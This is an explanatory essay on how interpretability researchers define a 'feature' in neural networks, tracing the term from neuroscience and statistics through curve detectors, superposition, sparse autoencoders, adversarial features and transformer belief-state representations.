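# Competing definitions of a feature in neural network interpretability

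## What do researchers mean by a feature, and what should a definition do?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes out the steps that the trained network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps by breaking the network into parts, which they usually call features. On a typical account, an image classifier recognises a dog's head because its internal state represents a floppy ear, short golden fur and a snout. Each of these is a feature, and later stages of the network combine them.

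Researchers have not agreed on what "feature" means. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review, describes satisfactory formal definitions as "elusive". Its more than two dozen authors come from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories.

### Layers, neurons and directions

A network processes its input in stages called layers. For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers called the layer's activation. A language model, which predicts how a text continues, keeps one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word) and updates it from layer to layer. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, so researchers speak of activation space.

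In some layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. This makes the individual coordinates special, and a coordinate in such a layer is called a neuron. Elsewhere, the coordinates are not special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could apply an invertible linear map to the space and undo it in the weights that follow, and the network would behave identically even though all its coordinates had changed.

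A direction is a line through activation space, given by a vector that may mix many neurons. To read a neuron is to look at one number. To read a direction is to multiply the activation by the direction's vector, entry by entry, and add up the results. Take an invented layer with two neurons and the direction (0.6, 0.8):

| Photograph | Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
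| Cat | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0 |
| Car | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.8 |
| Piano | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |

Neuron 1 gives the same reading for the cat and the car, and neuron 2 gives the same reading for the cat and the piano. Only the direction gives a reading unique to the cat. Both neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that such neurons are common in language models. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not fully orthogonal.

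A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each learned unit is called a latent. In an intervention, researchers change an internal activation and observe the effect on the output.

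These methods support different conclusions, and much of the disagreement over features comes from confusing those conclusions. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. An intervention that changes how often the model refuses shows only that it has this effect under the conditions tested, not that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism.

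### Disagreement among the surveys

Surveys are where a field writes down its definitions for newcomers, so they are a fair place to look for agreement.

Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. They compare features to the cells of an organism. Their definition does not require a feature to be understandable to people. They cite adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to fool a classifier, as a sign that networks rely on patterns that mean nothing to us.

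*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature in terms of human understanding, as a "human-interpretable input property" that a model's activations encode. For example, given the token "dog", a model may extract the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the three surveys, adds a causal condition. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence or expression of a concept and is also causally relevant to it. The definition leaves the structure's mathematical form open, so it could be a direction or a curved surface. The survey seems to give both answers to the question that divides the two earlier surveys, which is whether a feature must be interpretable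 by humans. Its definition of a concept allows for units of information that have no natural human description, but it introduces features as representations of a "human-interpretable concept".

Suppose the activation along one direction in a language model rises whenever the text is about dogs. Suppose also that this direction splits into two simpler, independent factors, and that changing it doesn't affect anything the model writes.

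- Under the definition of Rai and colleagues, the model has a dog feature, because people can name the property and the activations encode it.
- Under that of Bereska and Gavves, it does not, because the direction comes apart into simpler factors, and those are the candidates.
- Under that of Barez and colleagues, it does not either, but because the direction has no causal effect.

The answers change for a pattern that the model relies on and that cannot be decomposed further, but that no person can describe. Bereska and Gavves would count it as a feature, and Rai and colleagues would not. For Barez and colleagues, the answer depends on which of their two passages is applied.

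Outside these surveys the word has further uses. Joshi and colleagues find it applied to single neurons, to directions, to the dictionary elements of sparse autoencoders and to the nodes of circuits (a circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular task). The main candidates for a definition are these:

- a concept that people can name and recognise;
- a direction in activation space;
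- a latent of a sparse autoencoder;
- a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron;
- an internal structure that changes the output when someone changes it;
- a variable in the algorithm that the network carries out.

Two more definitions come from outside the field. One, from information theory, defines features as the parts that allow the shortest description of the activations. The other, from philosophy, defines them as internal states whose function is to carry information about something else. People also combine definitions. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), another survey, combines the first two on the list by defining features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts.

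### Tests for a definition

The field may not need to settle on a definition now. Elhage and colleagues offer three working definitions and prefer one, but warn against becoming attached to any definition too early. They cite Imre Lakatos, the philosopher who described how mathematicians rework their definitions as they do research. Sharkey and colleagues add that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. Both points are reasonable arguments against demanding a final definition, but they do not show that any definition will do. The mathematicians Lakatos described revised their definitions because they found counterexamples, and a definition has to be fairly precise before anything can be a counterexample to it. Three tests help to tell whether a definition is precise enough.

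One way to judge a definition is by whether it is operational, meaning that it comes with a procedure for deciding whether something falls under it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, defines a feature as a unit in the autoencoder's wide hidden layer. This easily meets the standard, because anyone who has trained the autoencoder can list the units. Bereska and Gavves's definition is less operational. A researcher can show that something is not a feature by splitting it into simpler factors, but showing that it is one would require ruling out every possible way of splitting it, and the definition does not specify which ways to try. Bereska and Gavves also adopt a statistical criterion for patterns in input data and propose extending it to abstract concepts, but they give no procedure for the extension.

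One test of a definition is whether it is circular, meaning that only someone who already knows which things are features can apply it. Suppose someone defines a feature as whatever a clean neuron responds to, and a clean neuron as one that responds to a single feature. If a neuron fires for both cats and cars, nobody could use these definitions to decide whether it responds to two features, "cat" and "car", or one odd feature, "cat or car". Elhage and colleagues have the intuition that cat and car are features and that their sum is a mixture, but that intuition doesn't come from the definition. They call their own preferred definition, which is about neurons in large networks, "slightly circular".

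A definition that starts from human labels avoids the problem, because the labels come from outside the network and nobody has to know its features beforehand. For example, people sort photographs into those with dogs and those without, and a researcher then looks for a direction that predicts the labels. The definition of Barez and colleagues also avoids the problem in cases like this, but it has more difficulty with concepts that have no human description, which they allow for. Nobody can label examples of such a concept, so the main evidence that it exists would be the same structure whose status as a feature is in doubt.

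A definition of a feature predicts nothing by itself, but we can ask whether an experiment could disprove the further claim that networks are built out of things that meet it. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as "simply a subspace", meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat region through the origin of the activation space. Any activation space with at least two dimensions contains infinitely many subspaces, even in an untrained network, so no experiment could count against the claim that networks have features in this sense. They chose this definition deliberately, and they treat whether a given feature means anything as a separate question that needs its own evidence. By contrast, an experiment could disprove the claim that every feature is a single direction by finding a feature that needs two dimensions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which proposes a formal foundation for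 the field, treats the usefulness of any way of dividing a network into features as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can falsify.

A definition can do well on one test and badly on another. The definition in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* is operational and not circular, but it gives almost no information about the network under study, because a sparse autoencoder has units regardless of which activations it is trained on. The paper leaves how those units relate to human concepts to further work.

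### Why the choice matters

The definition of a feature determines what it would take to have found all the features in a model. Elhage and colleagues want a complete list for safety reasons. If researchers could go through every feature in a model, they might be able to show that it will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. Elhage and colleagues hope to show that no feature for deception takes part in particular circuits, a conclusion that would depend on how complete the list is. They do not expect to show that a model has no such feature, since a model that represents the world will have to represent its unpleasant parts too.

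If features are defined as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary of 16 million latents is automatically a complete list of features, even if it misses something the network uses. A dictionary of that size did miss something in GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted the dictionary into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

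A definition may also require features to be atomic, meaning not made of smaller features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger autoencoders learn latents that smaller ones miss, and that many latents in the larger ones can be broken down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. The smaller autoencoders' lists of features are therefore incomplete, and the larger ones' lists include many that are not atomic.

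Researchers disagree about whether this is bad news. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that such results look like failures only if one assumes that a network has one true decomposition. Life scientists study organs, cells and molecules without deciding which of them are the real parts, and different decompositions of a network may likewise suit different purposes. This seems right for many purposes, such as steering a model's tone. It is less satisfactory for the safety argument, where the purpose is to rule something out, because a list of parts that omits the relevant one can't do that.

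The definition also determines what counts as a counterexample. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models represent some things in a circle. The standard example is the days of the week. According to a summary from the research institute IAIFI, the models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for arithmetic with days and months. When Engels and colleagues moved a model's internal state along the circle, the output changed as they predicted.

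The circle appears to refute the definition of a feature as a single direction. It is compatible with Barez and colleagues' definition, since a circle is a geometric structure. One could still defend the single-direction definition by treating the circle as two features, its horizontal and vertical coordinates, each with its own direction. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

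The defender can keep the single directions only by giving up the idea that each feature is separate and intelligible. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle with Monday at zero degrees, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate. That coordinate alone doesn't represent any day or obvious group of days. The two coordinates also aren't independent, because on a circle each one determines the other up to its sign. Engels and colleagues rule out this reply by defining when a feature with several dimensions is irreducible.

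## Where did the word come from, and how did its meaning change?

Interpretability researchers took the word "feature" from neuroscience, where it meant whatever in a scene makes a nerve cell fire, and from statistics, where it meant a measured quantity that goes into a model. In both fields, a feature belonged to the input. Researchers began describing features as the parts of a network about sixty years later.

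### Cells that respond to patterns

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded the activity of single fibres in the optic nerve of frogs. Earlier experimenters had tested such fibres with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that spots were the wrong test, so they set out to try geometrical figures and the kinds of things that a frog would eat or flee from. They placed a grey aluminium half-sphere around the frog's eye and dragged small objects across its inner surface with a magnet on the outside. They found four main kinds of fibre:

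- contrast detectors, which fire when a sharp edge enters a small part of the view, and keep firing if it stops there;
- convexity detectors, which fire for a small dark object with a curved boundary, but not for a straight edge;
- moving-edge detectors, which fire for any edge, but only while it moves;
- dimming detectors, which fire when the light over a large area falls.

To test the convexity detectors, they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, and the fibres did not respond. The fibres responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". Philosophers still disagree about whether such a cell represents bugs or just small dark moving things.

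Lettvin and colleagues, describing earlier work on the frog's eye, wrote that each fibre "measures a certain feature of the whole distribution of light". A feature here is a property of what the frog sees, and the fibre measures how much of it there is. To identify the property, they looked for the stimulus that excited a fibre most, and then for the aspect of it that mattered when everything else varied. This is an operational definition, but its results depend on which stimuli the experimenter thinks to try.

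David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did similar experiments on the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, which they published from 1959 onwards. Many cells hardly responded to spots but fired strongly for a bar or edge of light at a particular angle. When the bar was turned by ninety degrees, a typical cell stopped firing. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that such a cell could detect a bar by adding up the outputs of several earlier cells that respond to spots along a line. This introduced the idea that complex features come from simpler ones.

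Oliver Selfridge had described a machine along these lines, called Pandemonium, in 1958. It was meant for tasks such as recognising hand-printed letters. One layer of simple processes, which Selfridge called demons, computed properties of the input. Later accounts usually call these feature demons. In another layer, a demon for each letter added up those properties with different weights, and a final demon picked the letter with the highest total. Selfridge wanted the machine to discard demons that contributed little and build new ones from those that contributed a lot. A property was therefore a feature if it helped the machine recognise letters, whether or not anyone had a name for it. Lettvin and colleagues thank Selfridge, whose experiments with pattern recognisers "helped drive us to this work".

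In 1972 Horace Barlow, who had also recorded from the frog's eye, turned such findings into a general theory, a "neuron doctrine" for perception. According to Barlow, each sensory neuron has a trigger feature, and faster firing corresponds to greater certainty that the feature is present. An animal's perception at any moment depends on a small number of active neurons out of a very large population. Each active neuron stands for a pattern of outside events about as complex as those a word describes. Barlow thus tied features to single neurons and to the sort of thing people can name.

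In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied the idea that few neurons are active at once to a learning algorithm. They gave it only natural images and a requirement of sparse activity, and it learned oriented edges like those that excite the cells Hubel and Wiesel studied. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trace sparse autoencoders back to this result.

### Microfeatures and input columns

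Geoffrey Hinton and others developed a different view in the 1980s, in which a network represents a concept as a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. Each unit stands for a microfeature, which may be finer than anything we have a word for.

In 1986 Hinton trained a small network on facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian. The input had a separate unit for each person and no information about what the people had in common. Some of the network's internal units came to encode a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family. Barez and colleagues cite the experiment as an early case of neurons that encode interpretable features. Both Hinton and Barlow could therefore assign features to single units, but Barlow thought a unit stood for something like a whole word's worth of meaning, while Hinton thought it stood for only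 a fragment of that.

In statistics and machine learning, a feature was an input column. In a table with one row per house, the floor area and the number of bedrooms are features that a model might use to predict the price. The last digit of the house number would also be a feature, even though it would be useless for predicting the price.

For a long time researchers designed such columns by hand. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009) describes deep networks as a proposed "automatic method for extracting useful features". The output of a neuron inside the network could serve as an input column for a classifier, so people called it a feature too, whether or not they knew what it meant. The paper says researchers had trouble evaluating learned features except by using them in a classifier. It proposes instead to measure how little a feature changes when the input changes in a way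 that should not matter.

### From pictures of neurons to circuits

Lettvin and colleagues had looked for the most exciting stimulus by hand. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, automated the search with a method called activation maximisation. They looked for

*x\** = arg max *h*(*x*), over all images *x* with ‖*x*‖ = *ρ*,

where *h*(*x*) is the neuron's activation for the image *x*, and *ρ* fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Without this limit, one could often raise the activation just by making the image more intense. The search starts from random pixels, works out which small change to them would raise the activation fastest, makes that change and rescales the image. It repeats these steps until the activation stops rising by much.

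Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting points for each neuron, and to their surprise most runs ended in roughly the same picture. They also tested each neuron's picture on the other neurons and found that the pictures were mostly specific to the neurons they came from. These were small networks trained only on handwritten digits and 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs. Using "feature" for both the pattern and the neuron would do little harm if every neuron in every network had one such pattern that it responded to most strongly.

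Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2014) worked backwards from real photographs instead. Their method was already circulating in 2013, when *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* described it as approximately reconstructing each layer's input from its output. They used it to see which parts of a photograph had made a neuron fire. In the network they studied, early layers responded to edges and deeper ones to increasingly complex patterns.

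Chris Olah and colleagues improved activation maximisation in a 2017 article, *Feature Visualization*. The title became a common name for the technique, and people began to describe an image that strongly activates a neuron as a picture of a feature. This usage had a visible problem from the start, because the article also discussed a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, so a single neuron need not correspond to a single feature.

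Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, then set out three claims, which they called speculative:

- features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and correspond to directions;
- weights connect features to form circuits;
- similar features and circuits form in different models.

Features were now parts of the network. The essay's glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", which means any rule that turns an input into one number. It adds that the features in the essay are directions, and often neurons. A *meaningful* feature has to respond to some property that a person can put into words. The glossary therefore allows polysemantic features, and the claim that features are typically meaningful is empirical and could be false. The distinction was easy to forget in practice. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), from the same series of articles, begins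 "Some of the neurons in vision models are features", although every neuron is a feature under the glossary's definition.

### The case of the curve detectors

Many researchers doubted that neurons were meaningful in this way. Some argued that networks rely mostly on texture, or on patterns that people cannot see. To address this disagreement, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier (*Curve Detectors*, 2020). They thought each neuron detected curves at one orientation. This claim is easy to test because curves are easy to draw.

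The team first examined images that excite the neurons. Activation maximisation always produced curves, even when they rewarded it for producing different kinds of image. For one neuron, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each had excited it. The photographs that excited it most contained curves at the right angle, but many showed clocks, so the neuron might have been detecting clocks instead. The team therefore traced the activation back to the neurons in the previous layer and found that the curves in the photographs were responsible.

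The evidence is weaker for photographs that activate the neuron only slightly, many of which Cammarata had not labelled as curves. When the team weighted activations by their size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The team attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors. This is plausible because the tracing method revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but the neuron could still have some other, weaker function.

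The tuning experiments used a standard technique from neuroscience. As the team rotated a photograph, one curve neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one started. The team also used simple drawn curves, which gave them more control. Some of these excited a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference. The neurons also responded partially to straight edges and to angles, more strongly as the angles became rounder. But tiny changes in a curve could change the response greatly, and the ten neurons left gaps at some orientations.

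Lettvin and colleagues had this kind of evidence for the frog, but researchers can also read all the weights of an artificial network. Olah and colleagues found that each curve neuron gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The positive weights from a simple detector of similar orientation lie along the shape of the curve, so the neuron fires when short pieces of curve appear in the right places. Detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights. The other curve neurons have the same arrangement of weights, rotated. In the next layer, neurons that respond to circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces use the curve neurons as inputs.

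Finally, the team tried to write the algorithm themselves. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program they wrote to fill in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these detectors with the originals on drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, and found similar responses. The handmade neurons handled colour and texture less well. The similar responses are strong evidence that the team had understood how the network detects curves, because a badly mistaken account would probably not have produced a working detector. They are weaker evidence that the original neurons do nothing else, since many of those neurons' smaller weights remain unexplained.

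The curve neurons fit almost every available definition of a feature. People can name what they respond to. Each is a neuron, and therefore also a direction. Olah and colleagues found similar neurons in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. The curve neurons carry out a step in an algorithm that people have written down, and later neurons depend on them. Because the curve neurons had all of these properties, nobody using them as an example had to decide which properties made something a feature.

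### How the definitions came apart

InceptionV1 contained cases where the choice mattered. One neuron in a later layer responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether it responds to something these have in common and concluded that it does not. Another neuron detects cars, but the next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and Elhage and colleagues based their definitions on it two years later.

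| | Curve neuron | Cat-and-car neuron | Car information spread over dog neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches one concept people can name | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is a single neuron | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is a direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Polysemantic neurons also made the weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. That share was much higher in the early layers, where the curve detectors are, so the best-studied example was not typical.

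Language models made single neurons look even less like natural units. Wes Gurnee and coauthors searched several language models with probes limited to one or a few neurons at a time. Feucht and Bau (2024) recount in *Neuron Interpretation* that the search found single neurons for properties such as "this is Python code", mostly in the middle layers. In the early layers, neurons tended to respond to many unrelated phrases. Gurnee and coauthors also raised a problem with starting from human concepts. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet, so a researcher who looks only for "capital letters" could miss all three.

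Even the curve detectors no longer have an agreed description. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, and others filled the gaps in orientation between them. Cammarata and colleagues had partly explained these gaps by pointing to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder split one of these neurons into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover double detector. When Gorton increased the penalty on active latents, the double detector became weaker and the ordinary ones stronger, as expected if the double detector were an artefact. If it is, the layer has more curve features than curve neurons.

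Fel and colleagues, whose co-authors include Cammarata, argue that the neurons and the latents are both fragments of a single feature, the orientation of a curve. Their method looks for small groups of directions instead of single ones. When they showed the network curves at every orientation, one group stayed active throughout, and its activity traced a closed loop. They had allowed the group 16 dimensions, but three repeating patterns accounted for 89% of its variation. The main pattern completes one cycle as the curve makes a full turn, and the next completes two, so it does not distinguish a curve from the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

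The method assumes that features can have several dimensions, so finding one that does is not surprising. But the loop has much more structure than Fel and colleagues' random baseline, and it explains why some families of curve neurons respond in the same way to opposite orientations. Fel and colleagues attribute the large number of latents to the autoencoder, not the network. The ten neurons are harder to explain this way, because the network itself applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

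## Is a feature in the input or in the network?

The word "feature" can refer to the curve in a photograph or to whatever inside the network responds to it. Participants in the debate over the curve detectors all accept that the layer represents curves, and disagree only about which parts of the network do so.

In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams gives examples of papers that use "feature" in both senses. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, treats features as parts of the network, but it also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are parts of a dog. Elhage and colleagues mostly put features in the input, as when they imagine a neuron that fires only for the colour red, but they also conclude that curve detectors, which are neurons, "are a feature".

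Some of Williams's examples are weaker. Williams lists the phrase "neurons in sufficiently large models" as a case where features are inside the network, but Elhage and colleagues use it as the heading of a definition about properties of the input. They also usually write that directions represent features, not that directions are features.

Researchers still use the word both ways. Barez and colleagues define a feature as the structure in activation space. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a study of how networks lose old skills as they learn new ones, defines it as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and calls the matching direction a "feature vector".

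### Vehicles and contents

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the part or state of the network that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. On a road map, the printed lines are vehicles and the roads are their contents. Confusing the two leads to nonsense. For example, a polysemantic neuron responds to several features, so if features were neurons, it would respond to several neurons.

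The distinction separates two research questions. The first is what a model represents, for example whether an image classifier represents dogs or only fluffy things. The second is how the model represents it, for example whether single neurons or mixed directions carry the information, and in which layer. Williams and colleagues add harder questions of each kind, such as whether a language model represents its user, and how vehicles for objects and properties combine into a vehicle for a whole fact.

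Evidence that answers one question may not help much with the other. An experimenter can change the photographs to find out whether a neuron responds to curves or to clocks, but more photographs of curves would not show whether the neurons or the latents are the real units.

A network may also have no vehicle for something it knows. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Suppose AlphaZero prefers a move because a search 200 moves deep favoured it. The program then acts on a good reason, but no single part of it need represent that reason. Smith follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in calling such knowledge tacit.

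### Any function of the input

The most permissive definition on the input side, like the one in the glossary of *Zoom In*, counts any function of the input as a feature. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a formal version. They consider inputs *x* with a label *y* of +1 or −1, such as "dog" or "not dog". A feature is any function *f* from inputs to real numbers, rescaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. They then pick out two kinds:

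- *f* is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is at least some positive number *ρ*;
- *f* is robustly useful if this still holds under attack, so that the average of the lowest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*), over all permitted small changes *δ*, is at least some positive number *γ*.

To explain adversarial examples, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that ordinary photographs contain useful but non-robust features, which predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change. To test this, they took small photographs from a standard ten-class collection. They altered each one very slightly until a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, one of the resulting images might look like a dog wrongly labelled "cat".

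A new classifier trained only on the slightly altered, wrongly labelled photographs was right 63.3% of the time on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, against 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned only what people can see would give wrong answers on the ordinary photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original photographs. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs, and a definition of a feature limited to what people can see would exclude them.

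The definition is too broad. If one function measures how much an image looks like a cat and another how much it looks like a car, their sum is also a function of the input, so it counts as a feature just as much as the other two. Elhage and colleagues reject the definition because they regard such sums as mixtures of features rather than features.

Requiring features to be useful does not remove the mixtures. Suppose *f* has a usefulness of 0.6 and *g*, which is uncorrelated with *f*, has a usefulness of zero. Their sum, rescaled to a variance of one, is (*f* + *g*)/√2, and its usefulness is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. The sum still counts as useful, although half of its variance comes from *g*.

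Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) showed that such mixtures also make it harder to distinguish robust from non-robust features. Continuing the invented numbers, suppose an attack can lower the score of *f* only from 0.6 to 0.5, but that of *g* from 0 to −2. If the attacker can do both at once, the mixture's score falls from 0.42 to (0.5 − 2)/√2, or about −1.06. The mixture then counts as a "useful, non-robust feature", even though it is useful only because of the robust *f*, and almost all its fragility comes from the useless *g*.

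Ilyas and colleagues replied that their experiment rules this out. If the alterations in the harder version had flipped only *g*, *f* would still have indicated the wrong class, and a classifier trained on those photographs would have failed on ordinary ones, which theirs did not. This is a good defence of the result, but it doesn't fix the definition, and they agreed that finding a more comprehensive one was important future work.

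Usefulness also depends on how a network learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made versions of the same photographs that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on these versions by four methods, three of which do not use labels, and compared each network's accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on the full photographs. The lowest share of the full accuracy under any method was 79% for robust features and 31% for non-robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, not real features. That seems too strong, because a classifier trained with labels can rely on these patterns even if other networks would not. But the results are evidence against treating usefulness as a property of the photographs alone.

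Some adversarial examples may not involve patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular network.

Ilyas and colleagues have to look inside a classifier to say which features it uses, and they identify those features with the activations in the layer just before the output. This is easy because a neuron's activation is itself a function of the input. The same function can describe a pattern in photographs and a neuron's response to them, which may be why researchers switch so easily between the two senses of "feature".

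### Variables that are not about the input

Smith points out that a network might represent something that is not a property of its input, such as a loop counter, which records how many times a program has repeated a step. For example, a program that doubles its input three times computes 10, 20 and 40 when given 5, and 14, 28 and 56 when given 7. The counter goes 1, 2, 3 in both runs.

Researchers often work out what a neuron represents by comparing the inputs that excite it. That would fail for the counter, because at each step it has the same value for every input. The counter also isn't a feature under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, because rescaling can't give a constant a variance of one.

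Other internal variables do change with the input and could all be called functions of it, as a network's activations are once training has fixed the weights. But there are infinitely many functions of the input, and the reason to single one out is what it does in the program. Anyone applying the definition would first need to know the network's algorithm.

Smith gives no example of a purely internal counter in a language model. Something like an "*n*th item in a list" feature seems to exist, but Smith treats it as a property of the text, since the count builds up as the model reads. Smith argues that it would be surprising if every variable in a complicated computation had a meaning in terms of inputs or outputs. This is plausible, but it is not evidence that any particular network has a variable without such a meaning.

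The counter also complicates the distinction between vehicle and content. Iwan Williams defines content as something external to the model, which would make the counter a vehicle with no content. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. With that distinction, one could say the counter represents the number 2 without representing anything in the outside world.

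### Beliefs about a hidden state

A network might also represent something that is in neither the input nor the network. The best evidence comes from networks trained on symbols emitted by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between states at random and emits a symbol with each move. An observer sees only the symbols. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far.

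One simple machine emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who does not know where in the cycle the machine started would update as follows:

| Digits seen | Next step emits 0 | Next step emits 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

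In general, if *η* is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and the observer sees the symbol *x*, the new belief is

*η′* = *ηT*ₓ / (*ηT*ₓ**1**),

where each entry of the matrix *T*ₓ is the probability of emitting *x* while moving from one given state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The first and third rows of the table give the same prediction for the next digit but different beliefs. An observer who kept only the prediction would lose information that matters later.

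Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used such machines to test what networks represent. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol without showing them the hidden states. For a machine with three states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For one such machine, Mess3, the possible beliefs form an intricate fractal. The team used linear regression to fit a projection of the final layer's 64-dimensional activations onto a plane to the correct beliefs, and the projected activations showed the fractal.

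A regression on 64 dimensions might find a pattern that is not really there, so the team fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The fractal remained. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point. It also emerged gradually during training.

Beliefs and next-symbol predictions have much the same geometry for Mess3, so that result doesn't show that the network represents beliefs instead of predictions. A second machine in the same study makes the two easier to distinguish, because many of its 36 belief states share a next-digit prediction. It emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if those two differ. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between predictions poorly (0.31). For this machine, the beliefs could be recovered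 only from all the layers together, not from any single layer.

The team did not test whether the networks update beliefs by anything like the formula above. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses that question and interprets attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a text, as a step in building the geometry.

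Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, asked how a network represents several hidden processes at once. They ran five processes in parallel and combined their outputs into single symbols, with nothing to mark the parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, and tracking each process separately would take 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the network represented the processes in nearly orthogonal subspaces. But in these data, beliefs about the hidden states correspond one to one with predictions, so the experiment does not show which of them the network represents.

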